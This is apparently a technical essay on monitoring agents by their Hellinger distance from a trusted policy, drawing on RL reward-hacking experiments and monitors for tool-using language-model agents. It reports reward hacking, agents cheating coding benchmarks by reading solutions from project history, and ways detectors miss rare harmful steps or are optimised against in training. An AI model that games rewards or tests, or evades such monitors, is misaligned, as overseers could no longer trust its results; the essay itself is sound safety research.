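Suppose a simulated car uses the trusted policy's probabilities on 269 of the 270 steps in a traffic rollout. On the other step it accelerates into the car ahead, which the trusted policy would never do. H² is 1 on that step and 0 on the rest, so the mean is 1/270, or about 0.0037. Pan and colleagues' detector measured the distance only on every tenth step in traffic, so it would probably miss the collision.

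A second car has the same average acceleration as the trusted policy in every state, with half the standard deviation. Its passengers get a slightly smoother ride, but H² is 0.106 on every step, so its mean H² is about 29 times that of the car that crashed.

With a measurement at every step, the range would rank the two cars correctly, much as it worked better than the mean in the epidemic. But it doesn't distinguish one new action from another, because H² depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on their consequences. If the trusted policy never brakes hard, a car that does so to avoid a pedestrian scores 1 on that step, the same as the car that caused the collision.

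### Small differences add up

A difference that looks negligible at each step can become large over a rollout. Affinities multiply across independent steps, so if H² is 0.001 at each of 270 steps, the squared distance between whole rollouts is

H² = 1 − 0.999²⁷⁰ = 0.24

The steps of a real rollout are not independent, because each action affects the next state. The result still holds if H² between the two policies is 0.001 in every state, because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. Only the choice of action changes the affinity, and each step multiplies it by 0.999.

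For a policy that chooses evenly between two actions, an H² of 0.001 corresponds to a shift from 50/50 to about 54.5/45.5. Suppose a robot steps left or right at each of about 270 decisions. Under the even policy, it ends on average where it started, with a standard deviation of about 16 steps. Under the shifted policy, it ends on average 24 steps to the left. This drift is harmless on an open floor but dangerous if there is a staircase on the left, and H² is the same in both cases.

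### What a small distance guarantees

The distance between whole rollouts does limit how much worse a policy can be. Let P and Q be the probabilities of a rollout under the trusted policy and the policy under test, and let G be its return, the total reward. Suppose every return lies between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *a* + R. The expected loss from using the policy under test is

Σ (P − Q) G = Σ (P − Q)(G − *a*)

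Subtracting *a* makes no difference because P and Q both sum to 1. Since G − *a* lies between 0 and R, the loss is greatest when every rollout that has become rarer had the best possible return and every rollout that has become more common has the worst. The rarer rollouts have lost a total probability equal to the total variation, TV, and TV is at most √2 · H. Therefore

expected loss ≤ R · TV ≤ √2 · R · H

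Here H is the distance between the distributions of whole rollouts. The mean distance per step can be far smaller, as these figures for 270 steps show:

| H² in every state | H² between rollouts | Largest possible loss, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.027 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 100% (no guarantee) |

To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the range, H² would have to be below about 0.00002 in every state. An operator who estimates action frequencies from samples would struggle to confirm a value that small. With five possible actions, sampling noise alone produces an average H² of that size even after about 27,000 decisions in a single state. The guarantee is therefore mostly useful to someone who can read the probabilities directly from both policies.

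A large range of returns, R, can also make the guarantee weak. In *Correlated Proxies*, a revised version of their paper on preventing reward hacking, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report a true reward of −2,280 for the trusted traffic policy and a median of −57,380 for policies trained on the proxy without a penalty. R is therefore at least 55,100. Even a total variation of 1% would allow a loss of 551, about a quarter of the size of the trusted policy's score.

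This guarantee limits how much harm is possible but doesn't predict how much will occur. The loss reaches the limit only if the changes in probability fall on exactly the wrong rollouts. The same limit applies to gains, because exchanging P and Q gives the same inequality. Over a long rollout, the distance also soon gets close to its maximum of 1. It is 1 for the car that crashes and within one part in a trillion of 1 for the car with the smoother ride.

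### Results from imitation learning

The theory of imitation learning gives a stronger guarantee for some trusted policies. In imitation learning, an agent copies recorded runs of an expert without seeing any reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses the Hellinger distance between the expert's and the copy's rollout distributions to study how much less reward the copy can earn than the expert. The paper defines the squared distance without the factor of ½, so its value is 2H².

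Their first result concerns a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in a given state. If the total reward of every rollout lies between 0 and R, the copy's expected return is at most 8RH² below the expert's. When H is small, this limit is much lower than one proportional to H. If H² between rollouts is 0.005, for example, the limit falls from 10% of R to 4%. The expert does not have to be good at the task, and the result holds however the copy learned, so an operator could apply it to a deterministic trusted policy and any policy under test.

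A small H² allows much less change in behaviour when the expert is deterministic. Any departure from the expert is then an action it never takes, and moving probability to such an action adds far more to H² than moving the same amount between common actions.

The same reasoning applies to whole rollouts. Let *w* be the probability that the copy would match every action in one of the expert's rollouts. Averaging 1 − *w* over those rollouts gives TV, and averaging 1 − √*w* gives H². Since 1 − *w* equals (1 − √*w*)(1 + √*w*), and √*w* is at most 1, 1 − *w* is at most 2(1 − √*w*). TV is therefore at most 2H², and the loss is at most 2RH², a quarter of the published limit.

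For an expert that chooses at random, Foster and colleagues prove that a copy loses at most about 3.5σH in expected return, plus a term proportional to RH² up to a logarithmic factor. Here σ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected return. If the expert picks at random between two equally good routes, that choice adds nothing to σ, and a copy that prefers one of the routes loses little. This is the closest the theory comes to separating harmless differences in style from harmful ones, but calculating σ requires the true reward, which a monitor usually lacks.

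They also prove that a copy can get close to the expert from a limited number of recordings. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recorded rollouts, the standard training method gives an H² of at most 0.018 between the copy's rollouts and the expert's, with 99% confidence. For a deterministic expert, the loss is then at most 15% of R, however many steps each rollout has. This assumes that one of the candidates is exactly the expert's policy. If none is, the possible loss can again grow with the number of steps, depending on how far the candidates are from the expert.

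In one experiment, a neural network learned to copy an expert that controlled a simulated walking figure for 500 steps. During training, the estimated squared distance between rollouts closely tracked the average reward, which was higher when the distance was smaller. The distance remained a good guide when the network was trained on squared errors, although the training method's own error measure was then less reliable. But this was a single training run in which the network was trained to imitate the expert, so a larger distance mostly meant that it had not yet learned to do so well. An agent trained on a reward can move away from a trusted policy because it has found a better one or a way to cheat. Foster and colleagues leave open whether their distance is a suitable guide to performance in the real world.

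### Comparing the states a policy visits

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing policies by their *occupancy measures* instead of their actions. An occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. Later steps usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

Their example is the agent that gives insulin to a simulated patient. It makes a decision every five minutes, and it can give slightly less insulin each time to save money. Its action distribution would stay close to the trusted policy's throughout, but the patient's glucose would end up far outside the healthy range.

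They also prove that for almost any penalty based on an f-divergence between action distributions, including H², there is an environment where a policy can improve its penalised proxy reward while earning less true reward than the trusted policy. The proof relies on a state that the agent can leave but not return to. Suppose a hospital robot works in a ward and has a 1% chance per step of wandering into a basement, where it gets stuck. Another policy raises that chance to 2%. H² is only 0.0009 in the ward and 0 in the basement. But if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the share of time spent in the ward falls from about a half to about a third. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount of 0.1% per step, H² in the ward is a tenth as large, but the share falls by the same amount.

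A policy's average reward per step is the reward of each state and action weighted by the share of time spent there, which is given by the occupancy measure. By the earlier derivation, the loss in average reward per step is therefore at most the range of single-step rewards multiplied by the total variation between the occupancy measures. A long rollout does not by itself push this bound towards its maximum.

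A car that crashes at step 100 and stays on the verge spends 63% of its 270 steps in a state that the trusted policy never reaches, so comparing states would show a large difference. If the car instead hits a pedestrian and drives on normally, the harm occupies perhaps one step in 270. The states then differ as little as the actions did, unless the recorded state includes the injury.

#### Combining distance with the proxy reward

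Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a more informative guarantee by using the proxy reward as well. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation *r* over the states and actions of the trusted policy. They measure distance with the χ² divergence, which sums (p − q)²/q over all combinations of state and action, where q belongs to the trusted policy. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the trusted policy, then

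true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by a quarter of a standard deviation. The same proxy gain is therefore more suspicious when the policy has moved further to get it.

The guarantee requires the policy under test to avoid every combination of state and action that the trusted policy never visits. Otherwise χ² is infinite, even if H² is tiny, so a small Hellinger distance does not show that the guarantee applies. The operator also has to know the correlation with a true reward that is, by assumption, hard to measure.

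#### Experiments and costs

The experiments tested penalties during training rather than a detector. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the trusted policy, then measured the true reward. Besides traffic, the epidemic and insulin, they used a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The trained policies' figures are medians over five training runs, at the best penalty strength, and higher is better:

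| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst reward hacking. The penalty on actions left the epidemic and insulin policies about as good as the trusted one, while the penalty on states and actions allowed a large improvement for insulin and a smaller one for the epidemic. This agrees with the earlier detection results, where comparing states separated good from bad policies better than comparing actions did. But the table reports each penalty at its best strength, which a designer could not find without knowing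 the true reward. Results also varied between runs. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty on states alone, the median in traffic was −1,340 but the standard deviation was 22,600, so at least one of the five runs probably still hacked its reward.

Occupancy measures are harder to calculate than action distributions. A policy directly outputs its action probabilities for a state, but how often it will reach that state has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network, a *discriminator*, to predict which policy produced a given state and action. When the discriminator is accurate, its output gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Each round of training needed new rollouts from both policies and an update to the discriminator.

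A monitor could record the trusted policy's rollouts once, but it would still need enough rollouts of each new policy to train a discriminator. The discriminator could also be used to estimate H², which is 1 minus the average, over the trusted policy's states and actions, of the square root of the ratio of the new policy's probability density to the trusted policy's. The estimate would depend on what the state contains. If a camera image includes a clock and the two policies ran on different days, the discriminator could tell them apart perfectly and put H² near 1, even if the agents behaved the same way.

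### Agents that outperform the baseline

The table also shows how much room for improvement a trusted policy can leave. In the epidemic, the policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, compared with −12.26 for the trusted policy. An improvement this large requires a substantial change in behaviour. If all returns lay between −30 and 0, a gain or loss of 9.61 would require a total variation distance of at least 0.32 between the two policies' rollout distributions, and an H² of at least 0.05.

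A trusted policy of modest ability will therefore tend to flag the best agents along with the worst. Raising the threshold would let both through. A better trusted policy would reduce the problem, but someone has to find and check it first, and that may involve using the monitor.

Separate evidence about results is more useful. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes several indicators of whether an autonomous system is competent at a task. One compares the outcomes the system can expect with a standard that people set, and another assesses the quality of the method it uses to make decisions. An operator could likewise treat the distance from a trusted policy as one indicator, alongside estimates of the outcome. The right response to a large distance depends on whether commute times are shorter or longer.

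### Agents trained against the detector

Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could include a detector in the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the agent will then optimise against the detector, which would have to withstand this. Training rewards any change that lowers the score, whether the behaviour has become safer or has only moved to where the detector measures poorly. The weaknesses of averaging over steps, or of a comparison that ignores states, therefore matter more when the policy is trained against the detector.

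Training against a detector also makes its later results less informative. If developers penalise distance until every policy scores below 0.01, a score of 0.008 shows that the penalty worked but is little evidence of whether the policy is safe. A similar problem arises when developers discard each policy that sets off an alarm and train another until one passes. A second detector not used in training or selection can give more independent evidence, particularly if it measures something else, such as states or outcomes.

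A distance can still be useful for restraining a policy during training, even when it is a poor test of the trained policy. The penalties in the experiments did much more good than harm. Even the penalty on actions kept the insulin policy's median near −75,000 instead of −599,000.

### What to do with an alarm

One reply to these objections is that an alarm is a reason to examine a policy, not proof that it behaves worse. People approved the trusted policy after checking how it behaves. When another policy acts very differently, those checks don't cover it, even if it is better. On this view, an alarm about an excellent new policy is still useful, because someone should examine the policy before relying on it.

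This is a good answer to the complaint that the detector flags improvements, provided reviews take little effort and alarms are rare enough that people keep taking them seriously. It doesn't help with the car whose one disastrous action left the mean at 0.0037, because nobody would review that run. It also assumes there is time for a review. Reviewing a policy after the rollout can keep a bad one off the road, but an alarm at the moment of collision comes too late unless the system can block the action first.

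The reviewer also needs better evidence than the proxy reward. On the highway, the cars that stopped on the ramp raised the average speed, so a reviewer who checked the alarm against average speed would conclude that the new policy was an improvement. The reviewer would see the stationary cars by watching the steps with the largest distances, and would find the harm by measuring those cars' commute times.

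## Does the method work on language-model agents that use tools?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the Hellinger distance on the tool calls of a language-model agent. Comparing distributions of tool calls does work for the narrow purpose of detecting that a provider has replaced one model with another, and a related comparison helps people find misbehaviour in large logs. Whether the Hellinger distance would make a good alarm for a deployed agent depends mostly on how the operator sorts actions into categories, because a language model doesn't choose from a fixed list of actions.

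### From text to categories

A language-model agent acts by writing text, including tool calls that name a tool and give its arguments, such as "run command" followed by the command. Software carries out each call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The agent's state is therefore the whole history of the run, and two runs almost never reach the same state. To find out what a trusted agent would have done at step 30 of a programming task, an operator would have to give it the first 29 steps and sample its next action many times.

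Reading the probabilities directly rarely helps. Only some providers disclose token probabilities, and these reflect wording as much as behaviour. Suppose a trusted agent always reads files with the same command, and an updated agent chooses evenly among that command and nine equivalents. H² between their command distributions is 0.684, although the agents do the same thing. Small differences also build up over a command, as they do over a rollout. An H² of 0.01 at every token becomes 0.39 over 50 tokens. Some of these differences don't come from the model. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that the choice of graphics processor and the way a server groups requests can noticeably change a model's output.

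The operator therefore has to group the actions, and the grouping largely decides the score. Here are invented figures for a coding agent before and after an update:

| Tool | Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit file | Write code | 60% | 60% |
| Run command | Test the code | 30% | 15% |
| Run command | Install a package | 10% | 10% |
| Run command | Look for the answer in the project's history | 0% | 15% |

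If the operator counts calls by tool name, both periods have 60% "edit file" and 40% "run command", so H² is 0. Counting them by purpose gives an H² of 0.088, most of it from the new action. Counting them by exact text could give an H² near 1 even without an update, because most of the calls in one window would not recur in the next.

A list of categories also goes out of date as developers add new tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. If a new tool falls into an "other" category, its first use will hardly change the distance, so a separate alarm for unfamiliar tools makes sense here too.

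Even a tool's name can affect how often an agent picks it. *ToolTweak* (2025) offered two small models a choice between tools numbered 1 and 2, and varied which came first. One model picked number 1 in 72.6% of trials and the other in 65.6%. Moving from an even split to 72.6% gives an H² of 0.027, so renaming a tool could set off an alarm when nothing about the model has changed. *ToolTweak* also applies a Jensen–Shannon measure to tool choices, which is about as close as published work comes to the Hellinger distance. However, it compares the choices with an even split between tools, not with the agent's normal behaviour. (Its formula leaves out the usual factors of ½, so its values are twice the standard ones.)

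### The same tools in different tasks

Suppose a company updates an agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds, with half of its tool calls in each type of task. These figures are also invented:

| Calls compared | Look up a record | Change a record | Send an email | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60% → 60% | 25% → 25% | 15% → 15% | 0 |
| Questions | 80% → 60% | 5% → 25% | 15% → 15% | 0.045 |
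| Refunds | 40% → 60% | 45% → 25% | 15% → 15% | 0.025 |

After the update, when a customer only asks a question, the agent changes records in a quarter of its calls, five times as often as before. It changes fewer records during refunds, and the two shifts cancel out in the totals. With 200 independent calls of each type and a long baseline, the 5% threshold would be 0.0037, so comparing each type separately would raise an alarm for both.

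As with the hospital robot, the overall comparison can also show a difference when only the workload has changed. For example, H² would be 0.009 if refunds grew to 80% of the old agent's calls.

Separate comparisons require a label for each task, but customers write their requests in their own words, so a person or another model has to classify them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare categories of real traffic with those in a company's test data. It repeatedly shuffles the test data to estimate how large the distance would be by chance. Experts weight each kind of change, so that a shift in what users want can count for more than a shift in how formally they write. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar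 approach in a simulation with 3,000 prompts a week, and breaks down its score to find which of five prompt categories changed. Both methods monitor a model's inputs, so they could detect a change in workload but not in how the agent uses its tools.

The distance for questions still doesn't show whether the update did any harm. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about language models' answers and suggests giving each outcome a severity. If changing a record when the customer only asked a question has a severity of 10, the average severity per call in those tasks rises from 0.5 to 2.5. This is easier to act on than an H² of 0.045, although somebody has to choose the severities.

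### Has the provider changed the model?

Many companies use a model that someone else runs, so it can change without their knowledge. A provider may train it further, store its numbers less precisely to save money or add instructions of its own, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds that faulty routing may send requests to a badly configured server. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Its main criterion required the score to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations, whereas Azzalini and colleagues suggest three for their robots. Even with this strict threshold, the changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the providers replied that they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

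Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, detect such changes from tool calls alone. They avoid the problem of states that never repeat by creating the states themselves. In each of 20 test situations, the model receives a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could do the job equally well. The tools are in random order and have descriptions of about equal length, to keep order and length from swaying the choice. The auditor runs each situation 50 times on both the trusted model and the suspect one, and counts which tool each picks. Making no call and making a malformed call are counted as separate categories.

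The score is the squared Euclidean distance between the two sets of shares, summed over the 20 situations. To set the threshold, the program pools the answers to each situation, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times and raises an alarm if the real score is above the 95th percentile of the recalculated scores. The same procedure would work with the Hellinger distance, which would give more weight to a tool that only one of the models ever picks.

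AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs of 36 models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise none in 36 comparisons about 16% of the time, so AgentProv's rate may not be lower than intended. Instructions that a provider adds to an unchanged model easily change its wording but seldom its choice of calendar. AgentProv's more impressive result is that such instructions caused false alarms in 7% of its tests, compared with 67% for the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares the text of the models' answers.

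The same insensitivity limits AgentProv's usefulness as a monitor. A model's choice between two equivalent calendars reveals little about whether it will delete files or leak data. The distances in these tests mostly reflected how the models were made, and were smaller within most model families than between families.

### Searching a log for unusual actions

An operator who doesn't know which categories matter can let a program form them from the log. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for comparing groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, on what the agent did and why it probably did it, leaving out file names and other project details. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, which a standard program uses to place the actions on a flat map, with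 similar actions close together. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. It then marks the places where the group is overrepresented, and a person reads a few actions from each.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three programming benchmarks. In one of them, Commit0, agents must rewrite code that the designers removed from a project. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5, in which it recovered the original code from the project's history. Nobody had reported this loophole. After the maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

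The other two tests rediscovered known problems. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and the comparison was between the same model's actions on these tasks and on ordinary ones. On SWE-bench, a model called iQuest had been reading solutions from a project's history. The next table shows how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, to reach the first clear case of misbehaviour:

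| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing the groups is the step most like measuring distance from a baseline, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading actions from the densest parts of the group's own map worked almost as well. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, which again suggests that how a monitor describes actions can matter more than how it compares them.

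These counts also apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. A reviewer comparing five models would have to go through the suggestions for several of them, and most groups might contain nothing wrong. Zhong and colleagues report no precision, recall or false-alarm rate for the tool, because they designed it to suggest actions for people to judge, not to raise alarms. The tool needs at least two groups, loses much of its advantage if misbehaviour is equally common in all of them, and can miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one run.

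It also doesn't test the Hellinger distance, since the tool subtracts densities at each point without combining them into one score. A single score could easily have hidden the problem on SWE-bench. Commands that read the project's history made up 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions. If the other models had never used such commands, they would have added only 0.010 to H². An agent that differed from the baseline only in splitting its work 70/30 between two equivalent tools, instead of 50/50, would have an H² of 0.021.

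Language models that judge whole runs have been tested with and without examples of cheating found by Hodoscope. Six examples raised the AUROC of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, from 0.619 to 0.684, but made the strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them, perhaps because it focused on the cases it had been given.

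### The order of tool calls

Counting calls ignores their order. Suppose a hospital's agent normally looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses them and then recommends a department. If it recommended a department first and looked up the symptoms afterwards, its tool counts would be the same as usual, so H² would be 0.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks for this kind of fault. The program learns the usual order of tools from logs of normal runs and arranges the tools in levels. An agent may use tools on the same level in any order, such as recommending orthopaedics before or after psychiatry, but may not use a tool from a lower level too early. The program also learns the conditions under which each short sequence of calls makes sense. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist passes the check on order but fails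 the check on these conditions. Both checks use only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a company can record without access to the model's instructions or reasoning.

The test data covered a healthcare agent and a corporate purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96 respectively, far above the 0.32 from flagging every run. If the abnormal runs are the positive class and the scores cover all 1,600 runs, the healthcare score corresponds to at most about 45 false alarms (3.5% of normal runs) if there were no misses, or at most about 39 misses (13% of abnormal runs) if there were no false alarms. The false-alarm rate could be higher if the test left out normal runs that the program had learned from.

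Abnormal runs are probably much rarer in a working hospital than in these data, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The two agents also follow fairly regular procedures, whereas a coding agent can solve the same problem by many routes. A detector that had learned only the usual routes might flag many good runs. Liu and colleagues check rules instead of measuring a distance between distributions, so we can't tell from their results how well the Hellinger distance would do on the same runs.

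### Several agents, each within its limits

When agents pass work to one another, each agent's monitor covers only part of the route. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give a constructed example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, from a catalogue of risks they compiled with the help of generative AI. A company has 45 customer-service agents in three teams, each with its own monitor, and receives 45,000 contacts a week. When a customer's problem is partly technical and partly about billing, general support sends the customer to a technical agent, who sends them to accounts, who sends them back to technical, until five agents have handled one request. This happens to 18% of contacts.

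The scenario gives shares for each team and for whole routes, from which the distances follow:

| Monitor | Expected → observed shares | H² |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Resolved 85% → 84%, sent to technical 12% → 13%, sent to accounts 3% → 3% | 0.00011 |
| Technical | Resolved 72% → 71%, sent to a senior specialist 18% → 19%, rerouted 10% → 10% | 0.00009 |
| Accounts | Resolved 68% → 69%, sent to a manager 25% → 24%, rerouted 7% → 7% | 0.00007 |
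| Whole route | One agent 85% → 67%, two agents 13% → 15%, more agents 2% → 18% | 0.046 |

No team's share moves by more than one percentage point, and all three monitors report normal operation. The distance for whole routes is about 400 times the distance for general support.

A more sensitive threshold for each team would not solve this, because the shares vary too much in ordinary weeks. The scenario puts a one-point shift at 1.1 standard deviations of normal variation, so the 12% share has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If all 45,000 contacts start with general support and are independent, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points, which would make a one-point shift easy to detect. With the actual variation, a threshold based on sampling noise would raise an alarm in roughly two ordinary weeks out of three.

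The scenario's numbers are not fully consistent. General support passes on only 16% of its contacts, so 18% cannot loop between agents if every contact starts there. Because the scenario is invented, it can't show how often this kind of failure happens. It does show that the operator may need to treat the whole route as the outcome, which requires tracking each request from one agent to the next.

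*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports a similar limitation in a simulation. A detector that used only tool frequencies could not detect that agents were delegating work through longer and longer chains. Its score did rise when the mix of tools drifted, peaking at 0.388, but it fell to 0.270 within 38 steps because the detector kept updating its baseline to match the new mix.

Monitoring a distribution can still give earlier warning than waiting for a forbidden action. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulates agents with eight kinds of action, one of which is prohibited. In the drifting runs, the shares of the permitted actions change first, and the prohibited action becomes common only later. With false-alarm rates of at most 5%, a monitor of all eight shares raised the alarm during the first stage, when a monitor of the prohibited action had nothing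 to detect. However, the designers built this order into the simulation, and a real agent might go straight to the prohibited action.

There is less evidence from real agents, but it supports using more than one kind of monitor. Dubey collected 2,823 runs of live agents with real tools and compared his monitor with a language model acting as a judge. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which the agent's information had become corrupted. Dubey's monitor caught every case of corrupted information but did badly on goal drift.
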